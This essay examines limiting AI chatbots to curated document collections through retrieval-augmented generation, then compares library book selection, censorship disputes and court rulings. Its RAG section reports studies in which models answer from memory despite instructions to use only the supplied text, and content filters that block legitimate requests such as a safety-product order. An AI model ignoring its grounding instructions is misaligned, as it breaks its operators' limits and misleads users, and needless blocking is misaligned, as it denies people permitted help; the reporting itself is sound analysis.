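# Curated document collections as a safety measure for AI, and their hidden costs

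## How an AI system is limited to chosen documents

A curated corpus is a collection of documents that a person or an organisation has chosen by some criteria. Governments, publishers and software companies connect AI systems to such collections so that, for example, a chatbot for citizens answers from official guidance, or a research assistant answers from scholarly articles. They hope fewer answers will be false, dangerous or unsuitable for the people who ask. The curator is whoever decides what enters or leaves the collection. Librarians have long done this work, and people were already arguing about what to include, whose views to represent and what to do when someone objects before computers existed.

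The AI systems discussed here run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more text. Training also stores facts in a model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model. This parametric knowledge lets the model answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, without consulting a document. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) describes research that treats certain layers of the network as associative memories, in which engineers can locate and change single facts. Researchers understand less about how a question leads the model to a stored fact.

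The knowledge stored in a language model's parameters is hard to update and inspect, and the model can write false statements as fluently as true ones. To address these problems, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave a language model a second memory that people could read and edit. This memory was the text of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. For each question, a search component picked out the best five or ten passages, and the language model used them to write an answer. They named the method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The design is still in use, though their model had only 400 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

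"Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" reports a test that shows how much a model's answers depend on its document collection. The researchers listed 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the same model, without retraining it, who held each post, once with the 2016 Wikipedia and once with the 2018 one. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 text and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 text. When the text and year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% or lower.

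### One question, step by step

GOV.UK Chat is the British government's chatbot for official guidance, and its builders have documented it in detail. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record of the tool from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives a sample question: "How do I apply for a UTR?" (A UTR is a tax reference number.)

Much of the work is done before a user asks a question. The GOV.UK website, for example, has more than 700,000 pages. Its team removes whole types of document that are likely to contain personal data, and some content it considers unsuitable for a chatbot, which leaves about 100,000 pages. Software then splits these at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages, called chunks. A badly placed split can separate a rule from its exception. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends small overlaps between neighbouring chunks to preserve context.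 *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) checks whether the correct answer remains intact at each chunk size, because splitting can destroy it before any search begins.

Next, a separate, smaller network called an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

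When the UTR question arrives, pattern-matching software looks for telephone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds any. A language model then sorts the question by type: a greeting, a request for advice, something that GOV.UK content can answer. The UTR question is of the answerable type, so the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the system looks for the chunks whose vectors lie closest. A common measure is cosine similarity,

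sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

where q is the question's vector and d a chunk's. The value is 1 when the two point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The system keeps the k highest-scoring chunks and drops the rest. Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, call this the "primary decision-making component" of a RAG system, and it is easy to see why: for the purposes of the answer, a chunk that ranks too low might as well not exist. The team behind GOV.UK Chat also adjusts the ranking by type of document, as the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains, so that current and relevant guidance rises.

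The surviving chunks go into the prompt, the text that the language model receives. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a simple prompt for GPT-5 that consists of the five best chunks, the question and the line "Based on the following context, answer the question." GOV.UK Chat also includes each chunk's page description and headings, and instructs its model (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in the 2025 record) to answer only from GOV.UK guidance. Another model pass checks the draft for tone, quality and unwanted advice before the user sees the answer with links to the source pages.

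### Five places to set a limit

Anyone who wants to restrict what such a system can tell people has five places to do it. Different parties usually control them.

| Place | What a limit there affects | Who sets it in GOV.UK Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | What the model learns in the first place | Anthropic; the service team trains no model |
| Collection | Which documents the system can search | The service team, which keeps about one page in seven |
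| Search step | Which passages reach the model | The service team, through its ranking weights |
| Instructions | How the model should use the passages | The service team: GOV.UK guidance only |
| Content filters | Which questions and answers get through | The service team, with checks before and after the answer |

The last row often involves more than one filter. *Guardrails for Responsible AI*, from the research software supplier Clarivate, explains that a model's developer and the cloud company that hosts it may each run their own filters. A curator can therefore choose every document in a collection and still have no control over the model's training data or the provider's filter.

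### Why the model's own knowledge stays

Choosing documents does not change the model's parameters. According to the DSIT record, the service instructs the model to ignore its training data. It can do no more than instruct, because the model learned facts in the same training that it needs to read English.

Lewis and colleagues (2020) found that, on one standard set of questions, their system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. They counted this as an advantage, but it is a fault in a service that promises to answer only from its documents. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that the leading models of the time answered correctly 35 to 62% of the time when the supplied text was insufficient. They also found that models without enough text gave wrong answers more often than they declined to answer.

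*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) reports a more controlled test of 39 open models. Each model received the same questions with two versions of a text, one containing the necessary information and one almost identical but without it. The models were told to answer only from the text and otherwise to reply "I don't know". Every model sometimes gave the right answer when the text lacked it, and within most model families the larger models did so more often. All but a handful answered without enough information more often than they wrongly abstained. Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 23% of the questions it should have declined and wrongly abstained on 7.5% of those it could have answered. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B answered 28% without enough information in its ordinary mode and 57% in its step-by-step reasoning mode. Olmo-3-7B answered only 12% without enough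 information, but it abstained on almost half the questions it could have answered from the text. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, so these rates may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Fasolino gave a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B three passages on unrelated subjects, and it abstained in all 147 runs, although it answered 83.7% of the same questions correctly with no documents. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the same model answered about 49% of the questions for which it lacked the information. The prompts and questions differed, but the difference between the passages is the likelier explanation. Fasolino's were unrelated to the question, while those used by Zhang and colleagues were on topic and lacked only the key information. If that is right, it is a problem for curated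 collections, because a search step returns the nearest passages it has, and when a collection falls just short of an answer, those passages will tend to be on topic.

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports that retrieved text can override answers that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 got right without it. A bad document in the collection can therefore make a model's answers less accurate than they would be without retrieval.

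Removing the facts stored in a model requires changing the model. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names of people, places and other entities in the training text with placeholders, then trained small models on it from scratch. Without documents, these models recalled almost nothing. With passages from Wikipedia, one of them answered 44.9% of a standard question set correctly, against 35.7% for a matching model trained on the unaltered text, and it declined to answer more often (19% against 11%). The approach is promising, but only those who train their own models can use it.

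Some newer designs instead make the model less dependent on documents. In *AdaSearch* (2025), the model first assesses whether its own knowledge is enough to answer the question. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) warns that tests of search agents, which look things up for themselves, can count answers from stored knowledge as successful searches.

### What curators hope to prevent, and what it can cost

False answers are the most familiar harm. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) defines hallucination as a response that presents incorrect information as fact. A good collection helps by giving the model text to work from, but only as far as that text is correct. Joren and colleagues define a text as sufficient for a question if it supports some plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true, so an answer can match its source and still be wrong.

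A correct answer can be dangerous, as when it gives a working recipe for an explosive. Leaving such instructions out of the collection may not prevent this, because the model may still have them stored in its parameters. Experiments have also found that retrieval can raise the rate of harmful answers.

Some material is unsuitable only for a particular audience. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) observe in *RAG-Safety-Bench* that what a system may return to a trained intelligence officer is very different from what it may return to a layperson or a schoolchild. A collection that suits one of these users will be too permissive or too restrictive for another.

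The first drawback of limiting an AI system to chosen documents is that some questions go unanswered. How often this happens depends on coverage, the share of users' questions that the collection has enough material to answer. The Government Digital Service openly accepts this drawback, preferring a partial answer, or none, to a misleading one where guidance is thin. Questions can also go unanswered because the search returns the wrong passages. When this happened in Fasolino's test, the model replied "Not enough information" to a question about Colin Kaepernick's football team, which it could name from memory. Over the whole test, which used only 37 distinct questions about well-known subjects, the model was right 77.6% of the time with retrieved documents, about six percentage points less than without any.

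A system can also answer readily but give only one side. Official guidance explains how a tax rule works, but a reader who wants the case against the rule must look elsewhere. Even a balanced collection can produce a one-sided answer. If the model receives only five passages and they all take the same position, the opposing texts ranked below them won't inform the answer.

Omissions that users cannot see are the hardest to correct, since people rarely complain about a page they have never heard of. GOV.UK Chat links to the pages behind each answer, but the links don't show the 600,000 pages outside the collection or the chunk that ranked just below the cutoff. Users can still find the missing pages through ordinary search because they are on a public website. They could not do this if the chat window were the only way to reach the documents.

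### Abstention, refusal and blocking

An AI system may fail to answer a question for different reasons. Indira Saravanan and Fraser recorded two of them by asking the model Phi-4 for a method of causing fatal car accidents. With no documents, the model gave a refusal based on the harmfulness of the request, replying that it could not assist because promoting harmful activities is not appropriate. When the experimenters supplied random passages about gardens and plants, the model gave an abstention, replying that the documents contained no information on the subject. Both replies are harmless, but an abstention depends on the information being absent from the documents, and someone may later add a document that contains it.

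A content filter works outside the model and does not take the collection's contents into account. On its Azure cloud service, Microsoft runs both the question and the answer through separate classifiers that detect hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm and grade it as safe, low, medium or high. In *Azure OpenAI API HTTP 400 content filter error*, a post on Microsoft's support site, a customer describes an order for a gas detection tube, a standard workplace safety product, that the filter graded as medium in one category and blocked. Microsoft's definitions also grade neutral historical references to genocide as medium for violence, which matters for library search.

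When a filter blocks content, the application receives either an error or an answer marked as filtered, according to Microsoft's *Azure Open AI content filtering*. The application's developer decides what the user sees. Clarivate describes researchers receiving messages that their request had failed, even when the material they wanted was academically valid.

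## How American libraries choose books and answer objections

A library cannot keep every book in print, and money usually runs out before shelf space, so some books have to be turned down. American libraries choose books under a written selection policy, which the governing board normally adopts and the staff apply. The policy sets out the criteria for selecting books and how the public can object to one.

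### What a selection policy contains

Most policies start with the library's purpose, the community it serves and the person responsible for choosing. They then list criteria, commonly reader demand, reviews in the trade press, accuracy, how current the book is, the standing of the author or publisher, the quality of the writing, price, and whether the library already has enough on the subject. No book has to satisfy all of them. A library can choose a popular thriller for reader demand alone, but a guide to household wiring has to be accurate.

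Because shelves fill up, policies also cover routine removal, which librarians call weeding. One standard method, Continuous Review, Evaluation, and Weeding, gives six grounds for it, abbreviated MUSTIE. Judge Kyle Duncan (2025) lists them in *Little v. Llano County*, a federal appeals court ruling discussed below: a book may be misleading (inaccurate), ugly (damaged), superseded (outdated), trivial (silly), irrelevant (seldom borrowed) or available elsewhere. Staff can check damage and borrowing by looking at the binding and the loan records, but whether a book is trivial depends on who is judging.

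For disputed subjects, librarians turn to the Library Bill of Rights, a statement of principles without legal force from the American Library Association (ALA), the profession's main body. The first version, from 1939, called for libraries to represent all sides of disputed questions fairly, as far as the available material allowed. The 1948 revision called for the fullest practicable range of viewpoints and said libraries should not remove works "of sound factual authority" out of partisan or doctrinal disapproval. The ALA dropped the condition about factual authority in 1967, so the statement now opposes removing a book for its politics even if the book contains errors.

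*Politics in American Libraries*, the American Library Association's guide to applying the statement that the association last amended in 2025, says libraries should collect diverse political views within the limits of their budgets and their communities' needs. They should not exclude an opinion because it is unpopular or offensive. Balance requires a variety of perspectives around each issue, but not the same number of books for every position. This is a sensible rule for a small library, but the librarian must still judge which positions deserve a place and how many books are enough. Duncan makes the same point more bluntly by inviting doubters to ask a librarian for the Holocaust denial section.

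### What happens when someone objects

Many complaints end with a conversation at the desk. If the person is not satisfied, the library opens a reconsideration, its formal procedure for reviewing a work that someone wants removed or restricted. Details vary, but the usual steps are these:

1. The person fills in a form that asks for the title, the objection, the action they want and whether they have read the whole work.
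2. The library appoints a committee. In a public library it usually consists of librarians, and in a school it often includes teachers and parents.
3. The members read or watch the entire work and look up professional reviews of it.
4. They compare the work with the selection policy and decide whether to keep it, move it, restrict it or remove it. They send the person a written decision with reasons.
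5. The person can appeal to the governing board, which normally has the final say.

Much of the procedure's value is that it slows everyone down. The committee has to judge the work by criteria the library adopted before the dispute, and it cannot condemn a novel because of one photocopied page. But the procedure does not cover books the library never bought.

The ALA advises libraries to keep a book available while they review an objection to it. Florida's House Bill 1069 requires the opposite. Kelly Jensen (2026), in *The Court Case in Oregon That Could Have Book Censorship Repercussions*, explains that schools must remove a book within five days of a complaint about sexual content and keep it unavailable until they reach a decision. Jensen, who campaigns against book removals, calls this a ban without a review. At the very least, the law lets one objector keep a book off the shelves during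 the review.

Moving a book is a milder remedy, but it can have much the same effect. The Eighth Circuit's *Fayetteville Public Library v. Murray* (2026), another federal appeals ruling, describes how Crawford County in Arkansas told its library branches to move every book with LGBTQ themes out of the children's sections. The branches put coloured labels on the books and shelved them in a new "social section". A child browsing the ordinary shelves would no longer find them, much as a chatbot's user never sees a passage that the search step ranks too low. A federal court stopped the practice in 2024.

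Arkansas has also written the profession's own method into law. Act 372, passed in 2023, requires county and municipal libraries to publish one policy for choosing, moving and keeping books and another for handling challenges. It also makes knowingly giving a minor an item that is "harmful to minors" a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Librarians and booksellers told a court that dozens of books on their shelves probably met that definition. The law therefore gives librarians a strong reason to remove a doubtful book before anyone challenges it.

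### Asheim's distinction between selection and censorship

All of this relies on librarians judging books on their merits, and critics have long suspected them of censoring books and calling it selection. In 1928 the lawyer Morris Ernst and his co-author William Seagle wrote that limited funds gave librarians a plausible excuse for not buying "objectionable" books. The library scholar Lester Asheim tried to answer this charge in his 1953 article *Not Censorship But Selection*, which became a classic of the profession.

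Asheim sets aside cases decided by law and considers the librarian who turns down a book that anyone may lawfully read, such as James Joyce's *Ulysses* after an American court cleared it in 1933. He imagines three people who cannot get *Ulysses* from their library. In the first case customs officers stopped the book at the border, in the second the librarian decided not to buy it, and in the third a local pressure group forced the library to take it off the shelf. Asheim asks why the librarian's decision should be called selection and the other two censorship when the result is the same.

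Asheim rejects reach as the test that separates book selection from censorship. A customs ban covers the whole country and a pressure group tries to control every outlet in town, while a librarian controls one institution, but in many communities the library is the only real source of books. The test would also give strange results. A small-town library that could not afford an expensive scholarly book would be guilty of censorship, while a big-city library that refused a book of minority political opinion would not.

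Nor does he accept the excuse that Ernst mocked. Money and space do force libraries to choose, but Asheim says it would be dishonest to stop there, since librarians would refuse some books even if money were no problem. They apply standards. He goes through four of them and finds that each would serve a censor equally well:

- **The author's sincerity.** Readers tend to find a view more sincere when they share it.
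- **Literary quality.** Readers also tend to think that the books they like are well written.
- **The effect on readers.** Nobody has solid evidence about this, and a censor can reply that it is wiser not to drink from a bottle that may contain poison.
- **The custom of the time and the community.** Most of the great classics would have failed this test when they were new.

Asheim concedes that librarians' standards are "essentially the same as those used by the censor", but he says a selector applies them to find reasons to keep a book, while a censor applies them to find reasons to reject it. Almost every book has faults, so in many cases this difference in approach decides whether the library keeps the book.

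Censors and selectors also read differently. A censor tends to judge a book by isolated words and passages, and may also consider the author's nationality, politics or private life. A selector weighs the content of the whole work and asks how a rational, intelligent adult would respond to it, whereas a censor worries about the weakest reader. Asheim writes that a librarian who rejects a book because it might cause trouble is a censor too, and has judged the book by a "devotion to three square meals a day". Librarians now call this self-censorship, and researchers have found that it is common.

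This is still good advice for a curator, who can start from the case for inclusion and read the whole work before deciding. It also applies to newer collections. GOV.UK Chat excludes whole types of document to protect personal data. That is a reasonable precaution, but in Asheim's terms it is a rule for rejecting, and it excludes pages by type without regard to what would be lost.

Asheim trusts the reader to weigh a flawed book as a whole. This part of his argument applies poorly to AI systems, because a retrieval system passes on only a few chunks, and the flaw may reach the user without the rest of the book. A curator who expects this has better reason to be cautious than a librarian.

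### Whether anyone can see the difference

Asheim's test depends on motive, and he knew that people flatter themselves about their motives. He therefore proposed checking what they say against what they do. The dispute in Llano County, Texas, shows how difficult that can be.

The county has about 21,000 people and three library branches. In April 2022 seven library users sued over the removal of books, and the case came to focus on 17 titles missing from the branch in the town of Llano. Seven were comic picture books such as *Larry the Farting Leprechaun*. The others included a sex-education book for pre-teens, several books about sexuality or gender for older children, two about the history of racism in the United States, and Maurice Sendak's *In the Night Kitchen*, which has drawings of a naked toddler.

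County officials generally testified that staff had weeded the books under the MUSTIE criteria. The users said this was a pretext and that the library director had acted on county officials' orders after residents complained. The trial judge believed the users and found that the main motive was to keep particular views from readers. Duncan ruled for the county but accepted that the commissioners had ordered the books removed in response to complaints. The professional criteria were loose enough to provide a respectable reason after the fact, since a book about a farting leprechaun, for example, can easily be called trivial.

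Two of the three judges who first heard the appeal sided with the users. They agreed that motive mattered but disagreed about which books the county could remove. One thought the county had removed all 17 improperly. The other thought it could lawfully remove nine of them as vulgar or educationally unsuitable, so the court ordered only eight back onto the shelves. Duncan took the disagreement as a sign that no workable standard exists.

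A court can at least question the people who made the decision. In October 2026, a divided panel of the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, ruled that current and former Florida school board members must testify about why they removed particular books. Law360's *Florida Board Must Testify In Book Ban Suit, 11th Circ. Says* explains that a legal privilege covers their adoption of a removal policy but not their decisions about individual books. This is because they applied the policy as administrators, not as legislators, according to Waagmeester (2026) in *School board members can be deposed for removing library books*. The ruling makes motives easier to examine, but only for people who can bring a lawsuit.

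A further difficulty for Asheim is that readers usually can't tell why a library has no book on a subject. The library may have rejected one, been unable to afford one or never heard of one. Asheim argues that motive matters even to readers who go without the book, just as a man who loses a leg to a surgeon is in a different situation from one who loses it to a sadist, but both of those men know what happened to them and the readers usually don't. After the Llano lawsuit began, the library put the 17 books behind the counter for borrowers who asked but left them out of the catalogue, so only people who already knew about the books could ask for them.

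A librarian's motive is easier to see across many decisions than in one. Over the years, a librarian who looks for reasons to keep books will build a broader collection than one who looks for reasons to reject them, and an outsider can compare the two collections. An outsider can learn very little by applying Asheim's distinction to a single missing book.

### The challenges of 2025

The ALA counts attempts to remove or restrict library material. American Libraries' *ALA Releases State of America's Libraries 2026 Report* (2026), from the association's own magazine, gives these figures:

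| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to censor materials and services | | 821 | 713 |
| Attempts aimed at books | | | 487 |
| Different titles banned or challenged | 4,240 | | 4,235 |
| Share begun by pressure groups, officials and decision makers | 35% | 72% | 92% |

Individuals started fewer than 3% of the attempts in 2025. The most targeted book was Patricia McCormick's novel *Sold*. According to the ALA, the most common reasons were false claims that a book was illegally obscene for minors, LGBTQ characters or themes, and material about race and racism.

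Attempts fell by 13% between 2024 and 2025, but the number of titles challenged in 2025 almost equalled the 2023 record. There were nearly nine titles for each attempt aimed at books. Many objectors evidently arrive with a list. Reconsideration works badly for lists because a committee that needs a few weeks to read one novel properly cannot read fifty in that time.

The ALA's Office for Intellectual Freedom compiles the figures from news coverage and from reports sent in by librarians and others. The State Library of Oregon's *Oregon Intellectual Freedom Clearinghouse 2026 Report* (2026), which collects similar reports within one state, quotes the ALA's definition of a challenge as an attempt to remove or restrict material because a person or group objects to it. Expressing dislike alone does not count. Because reporting is voluntary, the totals are a minimum and will miss cases in which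 staff were afraid to report or quietly removed a book themselves. The totals also combine successful and unsuccessful attempts, so they do not show how many books readers lost.

PEN America, a writers' organisation that campaigns against book bans, recorded 6,870 bans in the 2024–25 school year, covering more than 3,752 titles in 87 school districts (Chrastka, 2025, *When "Everyday Banning" Becomes the New Normal for School Libraries*). Its count covers only schools, while the ALA's includes public and university libraries, so the two totals cannot be added together or used to check each other. Both organisations also oppose the activity they count.

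The ALA reads the 92% figure as proof that organised politics, not worried parents, now drives the challenges. The size of the shift makes that plausible, but the categories can overlap. In Llano County, the users who sued said that four residents had led the complaints. The commissioners then dissolved the library board and appointed all four to a new one, which made these members of the public officials with a say in what the library bought.

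### Who has the last word in law

Library staff must follow the library's policy, but a governing board can overrule a committee or rewrite the policy. Whether the Constitution limits what the board may do is still disputed. The First Amendment forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech, which in most settings means officials may not suppress a view because they disagree with it.

The Supreme Court has taken up the removal of library books only once, in *Island Trees v. Pico* (1982). *Controlling the Narrative*, an article in the *Southern California Law Review*, describes the case. A school board in New York State obtained a list of "objectionable" books from a conservative parents' group and removed several of them, including Kurt Vonnegut's *Slaughterhouse-Five*, from its school libraries. The board called the books anti-American, anti-Christian and "just plain filthy". A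 student named Steven Pico and several others sued.

The students won by five votes to four, but no single opinion had a majority. The leading opinion said that a school board has wide discretion over its libraries but may not remove books to suppress ideas. It could still remove them for vulgarity or lack of educational value. Like Asheim, the justices who joined this opinion made the answer depend on motive. Justice White, who cast the fifth vote, wanted the case to go to trial and did not decide the constitutional question. The case then settled, so no court ever decided whether the board had broken the leading opinion's rule.

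Many lower courts followed *Pico* anyway. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, stopped in May 2025, when its judges ruled ten to seven for the county in the Llano case. Duncan's opinion gives two separate grounds for the decision.

All ten judges agreed on the ground concerning the right to receive information. The Supreme Court has sometimes protected a person's right to receive what someone else wants to say. Duncan argues that this does not include a right to receive books from the government at public expense, and that a disappointed reader can buy the book or borrow it from a friend. In 1953, Asheim denied that other sources were always available, at least in small towns. Duncan's argument is stronger now that anyone with money and an internet connection can order a book, but it is still weak for a child who has neither.

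The other ground is that a public collection is government speech. The First Amendment restricts how the government treats other people's speech, but not what the government itself says. Duncan points out that an anthology's editor expresses something by choosing the poems, as a city museum does by choosing which paintings to hang. A library's message, he says, is that the books it selects are worth reading; it does not speak in the voice of Captain Ahab. He adds that libraries have always made such judgements, and that early public libraries kept out most novels as bad for morals. Llano County went further in its *Brief in Opposition* (2025), arguing that libraries are supposed to discriminate by content and viewpoint. It quoted a Supreme Court opinion from a 2003 case on internet filters, which describes the librarian's job as separating "the gold from the garbage".

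Only seven of the judges accepted this second ground, so that part of the ruling is not binding precedent, even within the Fifth Circuit (Reason, 2025).

Opponents of the government-speech argument reply that readers do not see a library's books as a list of official opinions. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court covering seven states, doubted in 2024 that the public would see adding and removing books as government speech. In August 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Carlos Mendoza, rejected the argument when he ruled against parts of House Bill 1069. *Florida Right to Read Decision is a Positive Far Beyond the State*, by the library campaign group EveryLibrary, quotes him as saying that the government-speech label "only serves to stifle disfavored viewpoints". The Llano library users' *Petition For A Writ Of Certiorari* (2025) asked the Supreme Court to hear their case and similarly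 warned that the ruling against them would protect flagrant discrimination.

At an Eleventh Circuit hearing in April 2026, two judges asked how Florida's government-speech argument would apply to extreme cases. Bloomberg Law's *Book Removal Is 'Government Speech,' Florida Tells 11th Circuit* (2026) reports the state's position that it would be legal to stock school libraries with only Republican authors, only male authors or only pamphlets backing one candidate. That answer is consistent, since a government may promote its own views, but it means that the Constitution's free-speech clause would offer no protection against a completely partisan library. Duncan is right that every collection reflects someone's judgement, but that alone does not justify so large a conclusion. Newspaper readers can switch papers, whereas most counties have one public library system. If courts accepted the argument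 for library books, they would have little reason to reject it for the documents a government chatbot draws on.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the Llano case in late 2025. Its refusal sets no precedent, but it leaves the Fifth Circuit's ruling in force in three states. Courts elsewhere have been moving towards the county's side without necessarily adopting its theory. In April 2026, the Eighth Circuit held in *Penguin Random House v. Robbins* that *Pico* contains no ruling on the First Amendment. The court treated a school library as part of the curriculum, which officials may control for any legitimate educational reason. It also lifted an order that had blocked an Iowa law during the lawsuit, which continues.

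The Iowa law bars school libraries from holding any book that describes a sex act. That means judging a book by isolated passages, which Asheim thought typical of censors. Under Arkansas's Act 372, by contrast, the test is whether the work "taken as a whole" is harmful and whether it has serious value for minors. The Eighth Circuit let that law stand as well in July 2026. It ruled that the library users who objected to the required policies had no case yet, because the libraries had not adopted the policies and nobody had filed a challenge under them. One of the three judges also relied on the Llano ruling.

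The Eleventh Circuit will probably make the next major decision. Florida's appeal against Mendoza's ruling was still undecided there in late August 2026. The Arkansas Attorney General's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) shows that 21 other states support Florida. Law360's *11th Circ. Urged To Undo School's Ban On Penguins Book* reports that the writers of a children's book about two male penguins who raise a chick are challenging a Florida school's ban on it in the same court.

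For now, a library user in Texas who thinks officials removed a book for its politics cannot win a free-speech case in federal court. The user's remaining option is the library's own procedure, which the officials who ordered the removal may also control.

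## What studies of libraries found about avoided books and political balance

When a librarian decides against a risky book, there is no complaint form, committee report or court file to record it. Asheim called the decision censorship if the motive was to avoid trouble, but he had no figures for how often it happens. Later researchers have asked librarians about it and checked whether particular titles are missing from library catalogues.

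### What librarians say about the books they avoid

Marjorie Fiske, a sociologist at Berkeley, ran the classic study in California from 1956 to 1958. Librarians there worried about what anti-communist investigations and public fights over books had done to their profession. Fiske's team held 204 interviews with school librarians, school administrators, and municipal and county librarians in 26 communities.

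*The Fiske Report* (In the Library with the Lead Pipe, 2010) recounts that close to half of the librarians studied expressed firm support for the freedom to read. But nearly two-thirds of those with a say in selection reported deciding against a book because it or its author was controversial, and almost one-fifth habitually avoided anything that was controversial or might become so. The habitual avoidance matters more because it shapes a whole collection, while a single rejected book in a long career is enough to place a librarian among the two-thirds.

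Harmeyer's *Potential Collection Development Bias* cites Fiske's finding that even among librarians who believed in the freedom to read, 40% sometimes took controversy into account, particularly when they could find a more respectable reason for leaving a book out. Such reasons were easy to find. Librarians told Fiske's team that books must be "suitable", "appropriate" or in "good taste", and school librarians said that materials must supplement the curriculum. The GOV.UK Chat team likewise leaves out some pages as unsuitable for a chatbot. That may well be right, but an outsider can't check the decision from the word "unsuitable" alone.

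The meaning of "balance" varied just as much. Library schools used it for a well-rounded collection with set proportions for each subject. To working librarians, it could mean weeding old books, covering all sides of an issue, or weighing what readers asked for against what they might come to want. Fiske called the word "a semantic convenience", and many librarians applied it to whatever part of book selection they found hardest.

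Librarians with professional training were more willing to buy controversial books. Length of service made an even bigger difference, with veterans much more restrictive than newcomers. Asheim, who reviewed Fiske's book, suggested that library schools had begun to teach more about professional responsibility, or that years of attacks and weak support had worn the older librarians down. A single round of interviews cannot separate the two explanations.

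Busha surveyed librarians in the Midwest in 1972 and came to much the same conclusion as Fiske, and in 2002 Ken Coley found signs of self-censorship at more than 80% of the Texas public high schools he studied. These results make it less likely that Fiske's findings were due only to McCarthyism, which had not yet faded when Fiske studied California. One reviewer, Eleanor Smith, pointed out that the librarians in Fiske's study usually resisted strongly when outsiders tried to censor them. This is consistent with self-censorship, because a librarian can fight off one attack and then buy more carefully to avoid the next.

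Recent surveys cover a period with far more book challenges. School Library Journal's *Book Challenges Are Having a Chilling Effect on School Librarians Nationwide* (2023) reports that 37% of 729 school librarians said challenges had influenced what they bought, up from 27% in 2022. The 2022 survey, described in School Library Journal's *Censorship Attempts Will Have a Long-lasting Impact on School Library Collections*, had 720 respondents. Over the same year, the share who had faced a challenge themselves fell from 43% to 38%, so much of the new caution probably came from watching other schools or from new laws. The share who named new laws as an obstacle to buying books rose from 6% to 14%.

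The 37% figure is hard to interpret because "influenced" covers opposite reactions. A librarian in New Hampshire told the magazine that a challenge had strengthened a commitment to buying inclusive books. The survey's 47% figure for voluntary removals has a similar weakness, because librarians also remove books for good reasons. One in Minnesota had spent months clearing out a neglected collection full of outdated language and harmful stereotypes. Education Week (2023) asked a more direct question, and 53% of school librarians and media professionals said that controversies over book bans had made them less likely to choose titles that someone might consider controversial. That is higher than 37%, so the vague wording does not seem to have exaggerated the problem.

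Some avoidance is too subtle for a survey or catalogue search to detect. A Missouri librarian told School Library Journal about buying books in which children or parents come to terms with a child's sexuality, but not buying LGBTQ romances. That library could still appear well stocked in a count of LGBTQ titles.

In *Books and Barriers*, Schattle and O'Connor (2026) interviewed 11 of the 20 librarians in one large Texas school district in October 2023. Seven said the climate had pushed them to leave out books they would once have bought. One checked authors' social media accounts for anything remotely controversial before inviting them to visit. When a parent asked for more books with diverse characters, the same librarian wondered whether to check first what other schools in the district held, so as not to stand out. If every librarian did this, the collections would drift towards whatever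 the most cautious school would accept. Ten of the 11 felt that their administrators supported them, so this support had not removed the fear. The sample is tiny and consists of volunteers from a single district, but the interviews show how avoidance happens in more detail than a percentage could.

*As book bans decline, concerns mount over librarian and teacher self-censoring* (2025) describes a sharp drop in school book bans from 2023–24 to 2024–25. The pressure may have eased, or librarians may have stopped buying the books that people would have tried to ban. The ban counts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

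### A search of 6,631 school catalogues

Library catalogues show which books a library holds without relying on anyone to report it candidly. Kirsten Slungaard Mumma, an education researcher, compiled lists of best-sellers, prizewinners and books on controversial subjects, and in spring 2022 searched for them in the public catalogues of 5,240 elementary and middle schools and 1,391 high schools. *Politics and Children's Books* (Slungaard Mumma, 2024) relates these holdings to local politics, state laws and book challenges.

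Brookings' *Politics and school libraries*, her own summary of an earlier version, gives the size of the differences. She measured a community's conservatism by its vote in the 2020 presidential election and compared places one standard deviation apart. According to Chalkbeat's *Book challenges may have ‘chilling effects’ on new LGBTQ books*, that is roughly the difference between a district that narrowly preferred Joe Biden and one that Donald Trump won by more than 30 points. High schools in the more conservative place were 3.2 percentage points less likely to have a title from her list on race and racism, against an average of 16%. For LGBTQ titles, the gap was 4 points, or about 13% of the average. These gaps remained after she controlled for library size, the rate of new purchases and the number of students. Libraries in conservative areas also had more Christian fiction and more of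 the Dr. Seuss books that went out of print in 2021 because of racist imagery.

Library collections also varied with state law. In states that restrict teaching about racism, libraries were 3.5 percentage points (46%) less likely to have *The 1619 Project*, which puts slavery at the centre of American history. In states that restrict how schools discuss gender and sexuality, elementary and middle schools were 2.3 percentage points (about 26%) less likely to have an LGBTQ title. Brookings first published that gap as 3.6 points and later corrected it. Slungaard Mumma adjusted for local voting in both comparisons but does not claim that the laws caused the gaps. States that pass such laws may differ from other states in ways that presidential votes do not capture.

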